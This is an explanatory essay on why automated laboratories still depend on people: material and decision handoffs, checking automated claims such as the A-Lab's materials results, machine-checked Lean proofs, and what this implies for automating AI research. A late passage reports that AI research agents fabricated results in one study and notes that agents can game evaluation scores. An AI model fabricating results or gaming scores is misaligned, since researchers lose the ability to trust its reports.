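In a handoff of materials, a person supplies a machine with physical items, such as fresh plates or pipette tips, or takes items away, such as waste. These handoffs make up much of the upkeep that automated laboratories need. Automation often shortens this work without eliminating it. *Total Laboratory Automation Versus Manual Processing in Urine Culture Inoculation and Interpretation* reports that experienced hospital staff spent about 11 minutes on setup and cleanup for each batch of 25 samples when they processed samples by hand, and two and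 a half minutes when they used an automated line.

In a handoff of information, a person explains or reformats a result so that the next machine or person can use it. A scientist might match a file of readings to the right samples, or tell the planning software that a low reading came from an old bottle of reagent.

In a decision handoff, a person chooses or approves the next step. Laboratories keep some of these handoffs on purpose. *Urgent samples in clinical laboratories* describes the ultimate goal of hospital automation as processing samples with no human help except clinical validation of the results. AI companies also keep some approvals on purpose.

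The kind of handoff holding up the work matters because someone at home can approve an experiment or explain a result but can't refill a bottle in the lab.

### A three-hour run and a ten-minute handoff

Suppose a machine takes three hours to run an experiment, so it could do eight a day if it ran nonstop. Before each run, somebody has to spend ten minutes on it, and that person works from 9:00 to 17:00. The first run starts at 9:10, the second at 12:20 and the third at 15:30. The third ends at 18:30, when the person has gone home, so the machine sits idle until morning. It is idle for 15 of the 24 hours, although the three runs needed only 30 minutes of the person's work.

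The handoff reduces the number of runs from eight a day to three, although handling takes up only about 5% of each cycle. A forecast that counted only the handling time would therefore underestimate the loss. A person who worked ten times faster would still start only three runs a day, and a machine that ran twice as fast would do five runs out of a possible 16.

The laboratory could recover the lost runs in several ways:

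| Arrangement | Runs per day | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One eight-hour shift | 3 | Idle equipment |
| Batching: the person loads five extra runs before leaving | 8 | One mistake spoils several runs |
| Standing permission, if 80% of results are within limits | 5.7 on average | Nobody notices a bad result that passes |
| Standing permission, if 95% are within limits | 7.3 on average | The same |
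| Night cover | 7.6 | High cost, and tired or inattentive staff |

Batching works well for handoffs of materials. A rack holding five extra plates would keep the machine busy until 9:30 the next morning. But the person has to choose all five experiments before seeing any of their results, and some materials may spoil before the machine uses them. *A Hybrid Qualitative–Quantitative FMEA Model for Risk Management in Clinical Laboratory Automation* warns that high throughput can amplify a single error, and that staff may discover problems late when a line runs unattended.

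Standing permissions work well when a machine is waiting for a person to make a decision. Suppose the rack is full and the ten minutes are spent checking a result before the next run. The laboratory could let software start the next run whenever the last result falls within agreed limits, so the machine would keep working through the night until a result fell outside them. If 80% of results are within limits, it will do about 2.7 of the five night runs on average.

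Hospital autoverification, in which software releases ordinary test results, is a standing permission of this kind. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) studied it at a Turkish university hospital. The rules released 71% of individual results but cleared every result for only 21% of tubes, because a tube usually needs several tests and one unusual result is enough to bring in a specialist. The median turnaround time fell by only six minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones, against targets of 75 and 240 minutes. Presumably a specialist had usually been available before, so results had not waited long for review.

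Staff can audit a standing permission by checking a sample of what it lets through. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial in which two senior technologists reviewed 151 of 4,540 automatically released results and found none that the rules should have stopped. However, an error rate of up to about 2% could still produce no errors in a sample that small. The system went on to release 43,224 specimens in three months, and 2% of those would be more than 800.

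Night cover works for every kind of handoff, but in the example it means staffing another 16 hours a day for about 46 minutes of extra work. It is easier to justify when a delay is dangerous. In *When Hours Matter*, Corbella, Petazzoni and colleagues (2026) studied blood samples from patients with suspected infections at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. An incubator detects growing microbes at any hour, but someone must then stain the sample to see what kind they are. In 2019, when the laboratory worked 12 hours a day, the median wait for a stain result was 7.5 hours for samples that turned positive at night. With staff there around the clock, it eventually fell to 1.7 hours. The hospital also expanded its staff and gave priority to critically ill patients, so the night shift may not explain the whole improvement.

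According to *Diagnostic Approaches to Invasive Candidiasis*, only 12% of European microbiology laboratories work 24 hours a day to report results, even from blood samples. When a machine needs only a decision or information from a person, remote cover, which Berkeley's A-Lab uses for faults, would be cheaper than staffing the laboratory overnight.

### People's work in the GPT-5 protein experiment

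OpenAI and Ginkgo's experiment to make protein more cheaply involved all these kinds of handoff. Smith and colleagues report that the whole project tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates in six months, with 480 of those plates used in the six main rounds.

During each round, people mostly handled materials. The preprint credits eight people with preparing, loading and unloading supplies and doing the manual experiments, five with making stock solutions, eight with making the cell extract (the lysate) and six with monitoring the laboratory remotely. Some people did more than one of these jobs, and the preprint's list of contributions doesn't give the hours they worked.

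People also changed the experiment as it went along:

| Round | Plates | Changes people made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Reformulated stock solutions that the machines dispensed inaccurately |
| 2 | 32 | Asked GPT-5 to rank its ideas for new ingredients, and bought those they could find for later rounds |
| 3 | 64 | Afterwards, switched to a new DNA design and improved the lysate |
| 4 | 48 | Gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more data and a rival team's paper; re-tested the best mixtures, partly by hand |
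| 5 | 62 | Kept much the same approach |
| 6 | 128 | Wrote a scoring guide for selecting among GPT-5's designs |

The extra data in round 4 was a handoff of information. GPT-5 had previously received little more than the protein yields. In round 4, it also received the raw readings, the reagents' lot numbers, records of dispensing errors and the actual incubation times.

The last three rounds took two months and the first three took much longer, although the robots ran almost the same number of plates in each set (238 and 242). Machine time therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. It seems more likely that the project was waiting for people to fix solutions, buy ingredients and improve the DNA and lysate.

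The 40% cost reduction is from $698 a gram, which Smith and colleagues calculated from another team's 2025 paper, to $422 a gram for the best mixture. They used that team's prices for the lysate, the DNA and most other ingredients. The best mixture cost about 23% less per litre and made 27% more protein.

Part of this saving seems to have come from Ginkgo's standard procedure rather than from GPT-5's recipes. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the earlier mixture's cost, and the new one used less of both, but the procedure fixed those amounts for nearly every well. Performance also jumped in round 4, just after people had changed the DNA, the lysate, GPT-5's tools and the information it received. The experiment can't separate these effects. In GPT-5's favour, it had proposed several of the rival paper's key ingredients before seeing the paper.

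The improvement may also be specific to this protein. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on 12 other proteins, only six yielded enough to show up in a standard test.

### Approving a whole campaign at once

In the protein experiment, people stepped in between rounds. A person can instead approve the limits of a whole campaign and let an agent make the decisions within them. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, using a reaction that produces a dye. They compared six oxidants, the chemicals that drive the reaction, to find which gave the most product. On a 28-well plate, they tested each oxidant in four amounts and ran four controls.

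The measuring instrument handles one well at a time, so someone normally has to read each result and decide what to measure next. Here, a researcher approved the goal, the method, the permitted wells and the maximum number of measurements, and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent then chose a well to measure, interpreted the result and chose the next well. Separate software checked every request against the approved limits.

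The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes. In that time it submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results. Over the campaign, the checks rejected or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, mostly for routine reasons such as a well already being in the queue. One rejection stopped the agent from starting a measurement before the researcher had given it access.

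The campaign produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. Potassium permanganate was clearly the best oxidant, since the next-best ones yielded only about 7% to 8% as much product. Three chemists agreed with the agent's identification of the product, and a comparison with a pure sample confirmed it.

The researcher had asked the agent to measure every well, so this didn't show whether it was good at choosing what to measure. Liu and colleagues then tested the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, in 23 simulated campaigns that replayed the stored data and revealed each well's result only when the agent selected it. With one or two measurements, the agent never found the best well. With four it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more it always succeeded. It typically reached the best well at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a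 random order.

Random order is easy to beat, though. The best well contained the largest amount of its oxidant, so a fixed rule of testing the largest amount of each oxidant first would have found it within six measurements. Liu and colleagues say that a fair comparison would include such rules and standard optimization software.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised its limit from 20 measurements to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record and bypassed the approval step. In this case a person wanted the change and the agent stayed within the new limit, but a limit offers little protection if people can change it without another approval.

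People still had to hand over the materials. They pipetted the ingredients by hand, left the plate to react for 16 hours, stopped the reaction and filtered every sample before the agent could measure anything. Approving a whole campaign at once can remove many small decisions, but the agent could not run the full cycle without a way to prepare new mixtures.

### The loss of skill

Each of these arrangements leaves people with less to do until something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this can make them worse at stepping in. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, where operators who had once controlled the process by hand now watched a computer do it.

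Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest, to the operator. Operators who stop controlling the process lose their manual skill and forget how the process behaves, because people remember best what they use often. Yet they have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which takes more skill than usual. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned by running the process by hand, but their successors may never learn it.

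Watching for trouble is hard too. Bainbridge calls the job "very boring but very responsible" and cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice if it fails.

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should also teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job.

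The evidence for this comes mostly from outside laboratories. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, draws largely on accidents, especially in aviation. Strauch also cites an experiment in which people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automated one.

The concern that laboratory automation will keep scientists from learning practical skills rests more on argument than on measurement. da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, worry that young scientists in self-driving laboratories will never learn how a pipette feels when something is off, or when to distrust an automated result. Such knowledge mattered in the protein experiment, where Ginkgo's staff had to work out that some ingredients were coming out of solution and that others were too concentrated to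 dispense accurately, and they tested the remedies by hand.

Having too few staff can be as much of a problem as lost skills. *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory* notes that when an automated line fails, working by hand may be slower or impossible. In the urine-sample study, manual processing took more than four times as much staff time as the automated line, so a laboratory that had cut its staff to match couldn't keep up by hand even if everyone remembered how.

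Bainbridge's argument applies less strongly to most research laboratories in one respect, because they can usually stop. Pilots have to keep an aircraft flying while they work out what is wrong, but a robot with a jammed rack can stay idle until morning. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap.

In *Laboratory automation*, Halloran argued in 1993 that well-managed laboratories could use automation to retrain technicians, first as users of robots and then as developers. This retraining would help them with programming and repairs, but less with judging whether a chemical has gone bad.

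For now, frequent faults keep many laboratory workers practiced at fixing them. At the A-Lab, people have had to handle an exception at least every week or so. If better machines reduced that to one a year, a new technician could go months without handling one.

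## Checking what automated experiments claim to have found

When a rack jams at the A-Lab, the work stops and somebody gets a message, but people discover a wrong conclusion only if they check. In the best-known example, the A-Lab's robots spent 17 days making materials, and chemists took more than two years to determine what the robots had made.

### The A-Lab's original claim

The A-Lab's designers wanted to test predictions faster. Computers can calculate which arrangements of atoms should be stable, and Google DeepMind had published up to 2.2 million predicted crystals, far more than chemists could try to make by hand.

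As first published, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials (71%). The robots tried 355 recipes, 37% of which produced their target. The team counted a target as made if it formed more than half of the product. For 52 of the 58 targets, the team knew of no earlier report of anyone making the material.

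These claims depended on software that identified each product from X-ray measurements.

### How X-rays identify a powder

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction, so it contains many evenly spaced layers. X-rays scatter off these layers. At most angles the scattered waves cancel out, but at a few angles they reinforce each other and the detector records a peak. For X-rays of wavelength λ and a pattern of layers that repeats every distance d, the first peak appears where:

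λ = 2d × sin θ

Here 2θ is the angle by which the X-rays change direction. Most laboratories use X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so a pattern that repeats every 4.2 ångströms gives a peak at about 21°.

The positions of the peaks therefore show the spacing of the layers. Their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain, since atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so a single scan records the peaks from all the layers.

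To identify a powder, chemists calculate the pattern each candidate material would produce and compare it with the measured one. In a method called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts the spacing of the atoms, the amount of each candidate and other details until the two patterns match as closely as possible, then reports the remaining mismatch.

Nobody has measured an X-ray diffraction pattern for a new material, so the A-Lab team compared its samples with patterns simulated from the same computed structures it had used to predict the target materials.

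### How a good match can be wrong

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the most common mistake was to overlook disorder. In a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same positions at random, whereas in an ordered crystal each element has its own. Nearly all the predicted crystals were ordered, but chemists had already made disordered versions of many of them from the same ingredients.

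One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen that formed only after people had ground the A-Lab's product by hand and reheated it. In the predicted crystal, layers containing both metals alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. The two kinds of layer scatter X-rays differently, so the scattered waves don't fully cancel and should produce a small extra peak at about 21°. If the metals are mixed at random, all the layers scatter equally on average, and the extra peak disappears while the other peaks stay in almost the same places.

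The measured pattern had no peak at 21°. Leeman and colleagues conclude that the A-Lab made a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

For other materials, even a perfect scan might not settle the question. Tin and antimony have 50 and 51 electrons, so X-rays barely distinguish them. The expected pattern of one target, an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony, is almost identical to that of a disordered compound known since the 1980s. For a compound of magnesium, copper and vanadium, the A-Lab's scans started at 10° and so missed the peak at 9.3° that would have shown whether the metals were ordered.

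Szymanski and colleagues trained the software by rewarding it for reducing the mismatch in as few steps as possible, not specifically for finding these clues. They trained it on eight scans of a single lithium compound and tested it on three mixtures of two familiar materials. The software could change the size of the repeating unit and the amount of each material, but the settings they list don't include which atoms occupy which positions.

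A small missing peak may add very little to the total mismatch even if it rules out the proposed structure, and a slightly wrong peak shape can add just as much without being evidence against the structure. Leeman and colleagues therefore say that no mismatch score alone can show that a structure is even approximately right. A specialist looks at the whole pattern, considers which known materials the ingredients could have formed, and checks whether one of those explains the peaks equally well.

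### What the critics found

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 materials, made up of the original 41 and two that the A-Lab team had made with human help. They found these problems among the 36 that they list as full successes:

| Problem | Materials affected (of 36) |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
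| No evidence that the elements are ordered, though a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The database of known crystals already contains the material | 3 |

Some materials had several problems, and only one had none. The third row is the source of the claim that two thirds of the successes were probably known, disordered materials.

Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made three of its 58 targets as predicted. Other researchers had reported all three by the time the paper came out, so the critics conclude that the A-Lab discovered no new materials.

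That standard is a little harsh for one of the three, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. Szymanski and colleagues say it was reported, as a natural mineral, only after they had submitted their paper. The critics also had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't present their own fits as definitive. But their case doesn't depend on definitive fits. A team that claims a new material has to show that the material explains the data better than known ones do, and Szymanski and colleagues hadn't shown this for most of the 43.

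### The correction

*Nature*, which had published the paper, printed a correction in 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the platform's training data had included it by mistake. They also re-analyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, in work that reviewers checked. They report that the platform had reached the right conclusion for 36 of the remaining 40 materials and that the X-ray data for the other four were inconclusive.

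The A-Lab's record is therefore 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. These are not the same 36 materials as in the table above. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

The critics were right about novelty. According to the original paper, 52 of 58 targets had no earlier reports, but the corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a related material for 44 of 57. Such reports exist for 38 of the 42 materials that the supplement counts as made, including the two made with human help, but for only six of the 15 failures. The A-Lab was much better at making materials close to ones that chemists already knew. This is to be expected, since its recipes came from the scientific literature, but it makes the success rate a poor guide to how the laboratory would do with completely unfamiliar materials.

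The two sides still disagree about how many targets the A-Lab made. The correction gives 36 and the critics give three, a gap that is probably so large because they are counting different things. The A-Lab team used disordered versions of some targets in its analysis and still counted those targets as made. Leeman and colleagues reject this because disorder can change a material's magnetism, conductivity and performance as a catalyst. Re-analyzing the same X-ray patterns can't settle the matter for elements such as tin and antimony, which would require another kind of measurement, such as neutron scattering.

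Neither side disputes that the robots can mix, heat and measure powders without help. The mistake was partly human, because people chose the targets, defined success and wrote the paper, and the journal's original reviewers accepted it.

### More results for the same number of checkers

Computers now predict new materials much faster than laboratories can make them. Even at the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, trying all 2.2 million of DeepMind's predictions would take nearly 1,800 years. By speeding up synthesis, the A-Lab shifted the bottleneck towards the next step, working out what the robots have made. Leeman and colleagues warn that if people must do this analysis, and it is the slowest step, the robotic laboratory "may not move faster than a traditional one".

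Suppose a specialist needs one working day to check each claimed material properly. A laboratory that claimed 41 materials every 17 days would produce about 880 claims a year, but one specialist could check only about 220, leaving about 660 unchecked. If the robots worked twice as fast, about 1,540 would go unchecked, and the number of confirmed materials would stay the same.

An automatic checker is the obvious solution, and it works well if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the system that produced the claims. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 claims, 40 of them false, and a checker approves all the true claims and catches 90% of the false ones. It would then approve 60 true claims and four false ones.

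Now suppose that 30 of the 40 false claims come from an assumption that the checker shares. The checker misses all 30 and one of the other ten, so about a third of the claims it approves are false. Improving how well it catches the other ten would hardly help. At the A-Lab, the shared assumption was that each element in a crystal occupies its own positions. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, a database that contains no crystals in which elements share positions at random. It used the database's structures both to choose what to make and to simulate what a successful result would look like.

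A checker can avoid this by using a different source of evidence. Chemists can measure which elements a sample contains, or grow a single crystal, whose X-ray pattern reveals much more than a powder's. But these methods take extra work, and a crystal can be hard to grow. Software that compared every claim with the known alternatives could also help. This would take less work, but it would help only with alternatives that are in the database and that X-rays can distinguish.

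The same problem can arise in any field where AI makes it easier to produce ideas than to test them. As with drug screening, a longer list of untested ideas helps only if scientists can tell which ones are promising. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on a discussion with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Google DeepMind develops AI models, so it has little reason to exaggerate what holds them back.

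### Mathematics, where a machine can check the answer

If checking holds back automated science, research should move much faster in fields where checking takes little time or money. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where a computer can check some kinds of answer almost for free. AI systems in mathematics can therefore generate huge numbers of candidate answers and keep the ones that work.

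Computers can also check whole proofs. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians, or AI agents, write out every definition and logical step. A core program called the kernel then tests each step against fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds.

In October 2026, Axiom Math published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), about 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is roughly 15,000 pages long. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which turned it into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

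*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a serious mistake in a published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the main steps in the classification. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), dates the faulty proof to 1986 and counts 34 major errors in the literature as a whole. Human checking had missed the mistake for 40 years, but it was found within weeks because the step failed the kernel's check. The theorem itself is true, according to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), and Axiom worked with two specialists in group theory, Lyons and Solomon, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap.

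Both this project and the A-Lab produced results far faster than people could check them, but nobody has to read the proof's 43.1 million lines of Lean to trust it. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about four years. A sceptic can instead run the kernel and then read only the final statement, the definitions it relies on and the list of assumptions, an amount of reading that doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

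Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a similar project, in which dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2, so a reader can easily see that the Lean statement matches it.

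The classification is harder to check in this respect. Its list includes several infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, all of which need correct definitions. The kernel can confirm that a proof follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions match what mathematicians mean. In a separate attempt to formalize the classification, a team led from Tsinghua University in Beijing found it hard to judge whether the Lean code was faithful to the original papers (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). The team's system pauses and asks a person when it reaches a doubtful passage.

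Even so, humans have little left to check. By August 2026, the Tsinghua team had formalized four major theorems in about seven months. An earlier group of 15 people needed six years for one of the four.

### What people still do when checking is cheap

Making proofs easy to check doesn't show which theorems are worth proving or help mathematicians understand the proofs. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, spoke about AI at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he discussed why mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about the field's goals and values. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, describes expanding human understanding as the main goal of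 mathematics and reports a worry among mathematicians that publicity about AI's results misrepresents the field's priorities.

Whether this makes people a bottleneck depends on what the research is for. An engineer who only needs to know that a theorem is true can use it as soon as a proof checker accepts the proof. If the aim is for mathematicians to understand why it is true, the work can't finish faster than they can learn. Producing proofs faster may even leave them with more proofs still to understand, just as faster robots left the chemists with more powders to identify.

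AI research includes both kinds of work. A program can time new training code and test whether it gives the same output as the old code, which is close to a mechanical check. A higher evaluation score is more like a good match to an X-ray pattern, because a model may score well for a reason the researcher hasn't considered. No existing tool can judge which research proposals deserve compute as reliably as Lean's kernel checks proofs.

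## The argument from laboratories to AI research, premise by premise

Someone who expects a long gap between partial and full automation of AI research could argue from the laboratory record like this:

1. In laboratories, machines took over most of the steps in many procedures, and the steps left to people set the pace for years.
2. The causes were set-up costs, faults, handoffs, checking and the time that experiments take.
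3. AI research has the same causes of delay, to a similar degree.
4. AI systems will not remove these causes much faster than laboratories did.

The conclusion is that full automation of AI research will come well after partial automation.

Even if this is right, AI research could become very fast before it is fully automated. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* questions a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress because a few slow activities could hold back the rest. A comment in the discussion that followed, *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, supposes that AI research consists of 200 activities and that AI becomes superhuman at 190 of them. If the other ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster, but a year's research would then take less than four days.

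### Weak incentives and selected cases

Laboratories may have stayed partly manual because they had little reason to automate. Holland and Davies (2020), in *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, describe an "automation gap" between university laboratories and industrial or clinical ones, which they attribute to short-term funding, procedures that vary a lot, and a culture of investing in people over equipment. They cite a study in which 89% of life science articles described at least one manual procedure that had an automated alternative. The share of all laboratory work that machines could have done is probably much lower than 89%, but many laboratories didn't use suitable machines that already existed.

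The costs help to explain why. *Automation is coming to life science* puts the price of one kind of liquid-handling robot at about $300,000, plus $30,000 a year for servicing, or about $450,000 over five years. Students graduate by the time they have learned to use it well. Holland also points out in Technology Networks' *Towards the Lab of the Future* that it is hard to link a robot to a rise in published papers, the main measure of a laboratory's success.

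AI companies have much stronger incentives to automate their research than laboratories do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that automating AI research would give a company a major competitive edge, and that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work. Their researchers can also improve the tool they use, whereas a biologist usually has to wait for an instrument maker to do it.

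Most laboratories weren't trying to remove the last human step. According to Holland and Davies, most university laboratory equipment does things that people can't do by hand, such as spinning samples at high speed, and machines that replace manual handling are rarer. OpenAI, by contrast, has set a date for building an automated researcher.

But weak incentives can't explain the whole delay. Drug companies have large budgets and profit from finding drugs sooner, yet by Ginkgo's estimate they do most of their laboratory work at manual benches. The battery researchers at Argonne bought extra equipment and still struggled with air leaks and dissolving plates.

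The choice of cases also matters. Someone looking for bottlenecks will pick laboratories that have them, and may overlook routine blood analysis, where machines do nearly everything. Self-driving laboratories also attract attention while they are still prototypes, which makes automation look less reliable than it is in mature use. But selection can also work in the other direction, since a team is more likely to publish a paper about a robot that worked than about one that went unused. *Automation and artificial intelligence in the clinical microbiology laboratory* notes that the evidence for automation's benefits is strongest in standardized, high-volume work. We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel out, so we can't use the record to estimate a typical delay for AI companies.

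### Physical causes and the others

Only some of the causes were physical. If laboratory staff could have copied any sample at will and returned it to an earlier state, a broken crucible or a dropped plate would hardly have mattered. But the A-Lab's chemists would still have misidentified some of their powders, and drug companies would still have chosen compounds using tests that poorly predicted what happened in patients.

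Connecting the equipment was partly a physical problem and partly a result of the lack of agreed standards. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, give physical reasons why an instrument is harder for an AI agent to control than a program is: it uses up chemicals and irreplaceable samples, it needs exclusive access while it runs, and a wrong command can injure someone. But the A-Lab also needed a hand-coded adapter for each of its 28 devices, because they had no common way to communicate.

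If five control programs each had to work with all 28 devices, that could take 140 separate connections without a standard. With one, it would take 33, one for each program and each device. Software developers faced the same problem when they connected AI agents to tools and to each other, and they settled on shared protocols within about a year. Zhu and colleagues have designed an equivalent for instruments, but it is only a specification so far.

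Some integration work would remain even if every instrument used the same protocol. King (2026), who led the work on the robot scientist Adam, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that machines can already do the individual components of science and that the central problem is integrating them. This includes connecting equipment and data formats, but also combining skills such as causal reasoning, simulation and experimental design. Researchers who never handle a physical sample need most of these skills too.

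Physical matter therefore explains most of the faults and nearly all the loading and unloading. It explains only part of the set-up cost and little of the difficulty in choosing experiments or interpreting results.

### The same causes in AI research

The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) says computational research has an advantage because its materials are already digital and researchers can run, replay and inspect them. Such materials help much more with some causes of delay than with others.

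| Cause | In laboratories | In AI research | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Engineers adjust each procedure to each machine | Working code can be copied, but new ideas need new code and data | Low |
| Faults | Often mechanical, and may destroy the sample | Frequent in large computing clusters, but a run can restart from a saved copy | Low for crashes, higher for hidden errors |
| Handoffs of materials | Staff load, unload and clean | None during an experiment, though people repair the data centre | Low |
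| Handoffs of decisions | People choose goals and approve experiments | People choose research directions and approve large runs | High |
| Checking | A test may not predict what matters | An evaluation or small run may not predict how a large model behaves | High |
| Experiment time | Hours to weeks for many reactions and cell cultures | Often short for small runs, but months for the largest | Depends on the experiment |

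AI training can tolerate frequent hardware failures because it can restart from a saved copy of the model. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip fails once every five years on average. A chip will then fail about every 4.4 hours, or nearly 500 times during the run. A laboratory robot with that many faults would need constant attention. But the training program regularly saves the partly trained model, so if each failure delays training by half an hour, the failures together add only about ten days.

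Restarting a run doesn't help if the problem is in the code or the data, because the problem will recur. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists monitoring large experiments for signs of failure as one of AI researchers' tasks. Some errors don't stop the run, and the company may find them only when the finished model performs badly.

Copying an experiment is free, but running the copy takes compute, and the largest experiments are slow. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, whereas the incubation in Ginkgo's protein experiment took 20 hours. A company can partly avoid long training runs by improving a model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach the same ability with less training. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

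More compute doesn't always help, though. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was given faster chips for eight research projects, with three attempts at each. The papers' average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concludes that the agent's experiment design was the limiting factor. This is weak evidence about AI companies, which run much larger experiments. The scores are also doubtful, because the study found that automated reviewers rate AI-written papers more generously than people do.

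Checking may be even harder in AI research than in a laboratory. King observes that the physical world isn't trying to deceive the scientist. But an AI agent that designs an experiment, runs it and writes the report can make up results, and *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found substantial fabrication in its agents' work. An agent can also learn to get a high score in a way the researcher didn't intend.

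### Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

Laboratory robots were specialized. A faster liquid handler couldn't clear a jammed rack or write the software for the next instrument, so people had to deal with each remaining problem. An AI agent, by contrast, can work on whichever part of the research is currently slow.

This is already possible with some laboratory equipment. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), ChatGPT wrote the control programs for two instruments. One had a non-standard connection, so the researchers gave ChatGPT information from the manufacturer's documentation. People still assembled the hardware and confirmed that each step worked before ChatGPT wrote the next one. In AI research, the agent can often run the test itself. In an example from Anthropic, an update crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and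 Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

AI agents also improve much faster than laboratory robots. A laboratory may have to buy a new robot to upgrade, whereas Chan and colleagues note that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how good AI models are at choosing experiments. They gave each model eight problems in AI research and up to 40 hours on one chip per attempt. The model decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions.

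The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, was only 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months.

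These results are hard to reconcile with the premise that AI will remove bottlenecks no faster than laboratories did. They cover the choice of experiments, which relies more on judgement than writing code does. But somebody else had already chosen the problem, and the models could get quick feedback on their performance.

### Tasks with little feedback

The last tasks left to people may be the ones with the least feedback. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation would go. On one view, AI takes over the tasks that are unusually easy to describe and assess, so rapid progress on them only brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

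Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied partly on models making many attempts and learning which ones succeed. This method is hard to apply to choosing research directions, because a direction may take a year to prove good or bad, and a company can't pursue thousands of them to create training examples.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested a mild version of this problem by hiding the scoring method for four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The fall wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison favored the experts because they had known how the scoring worked.

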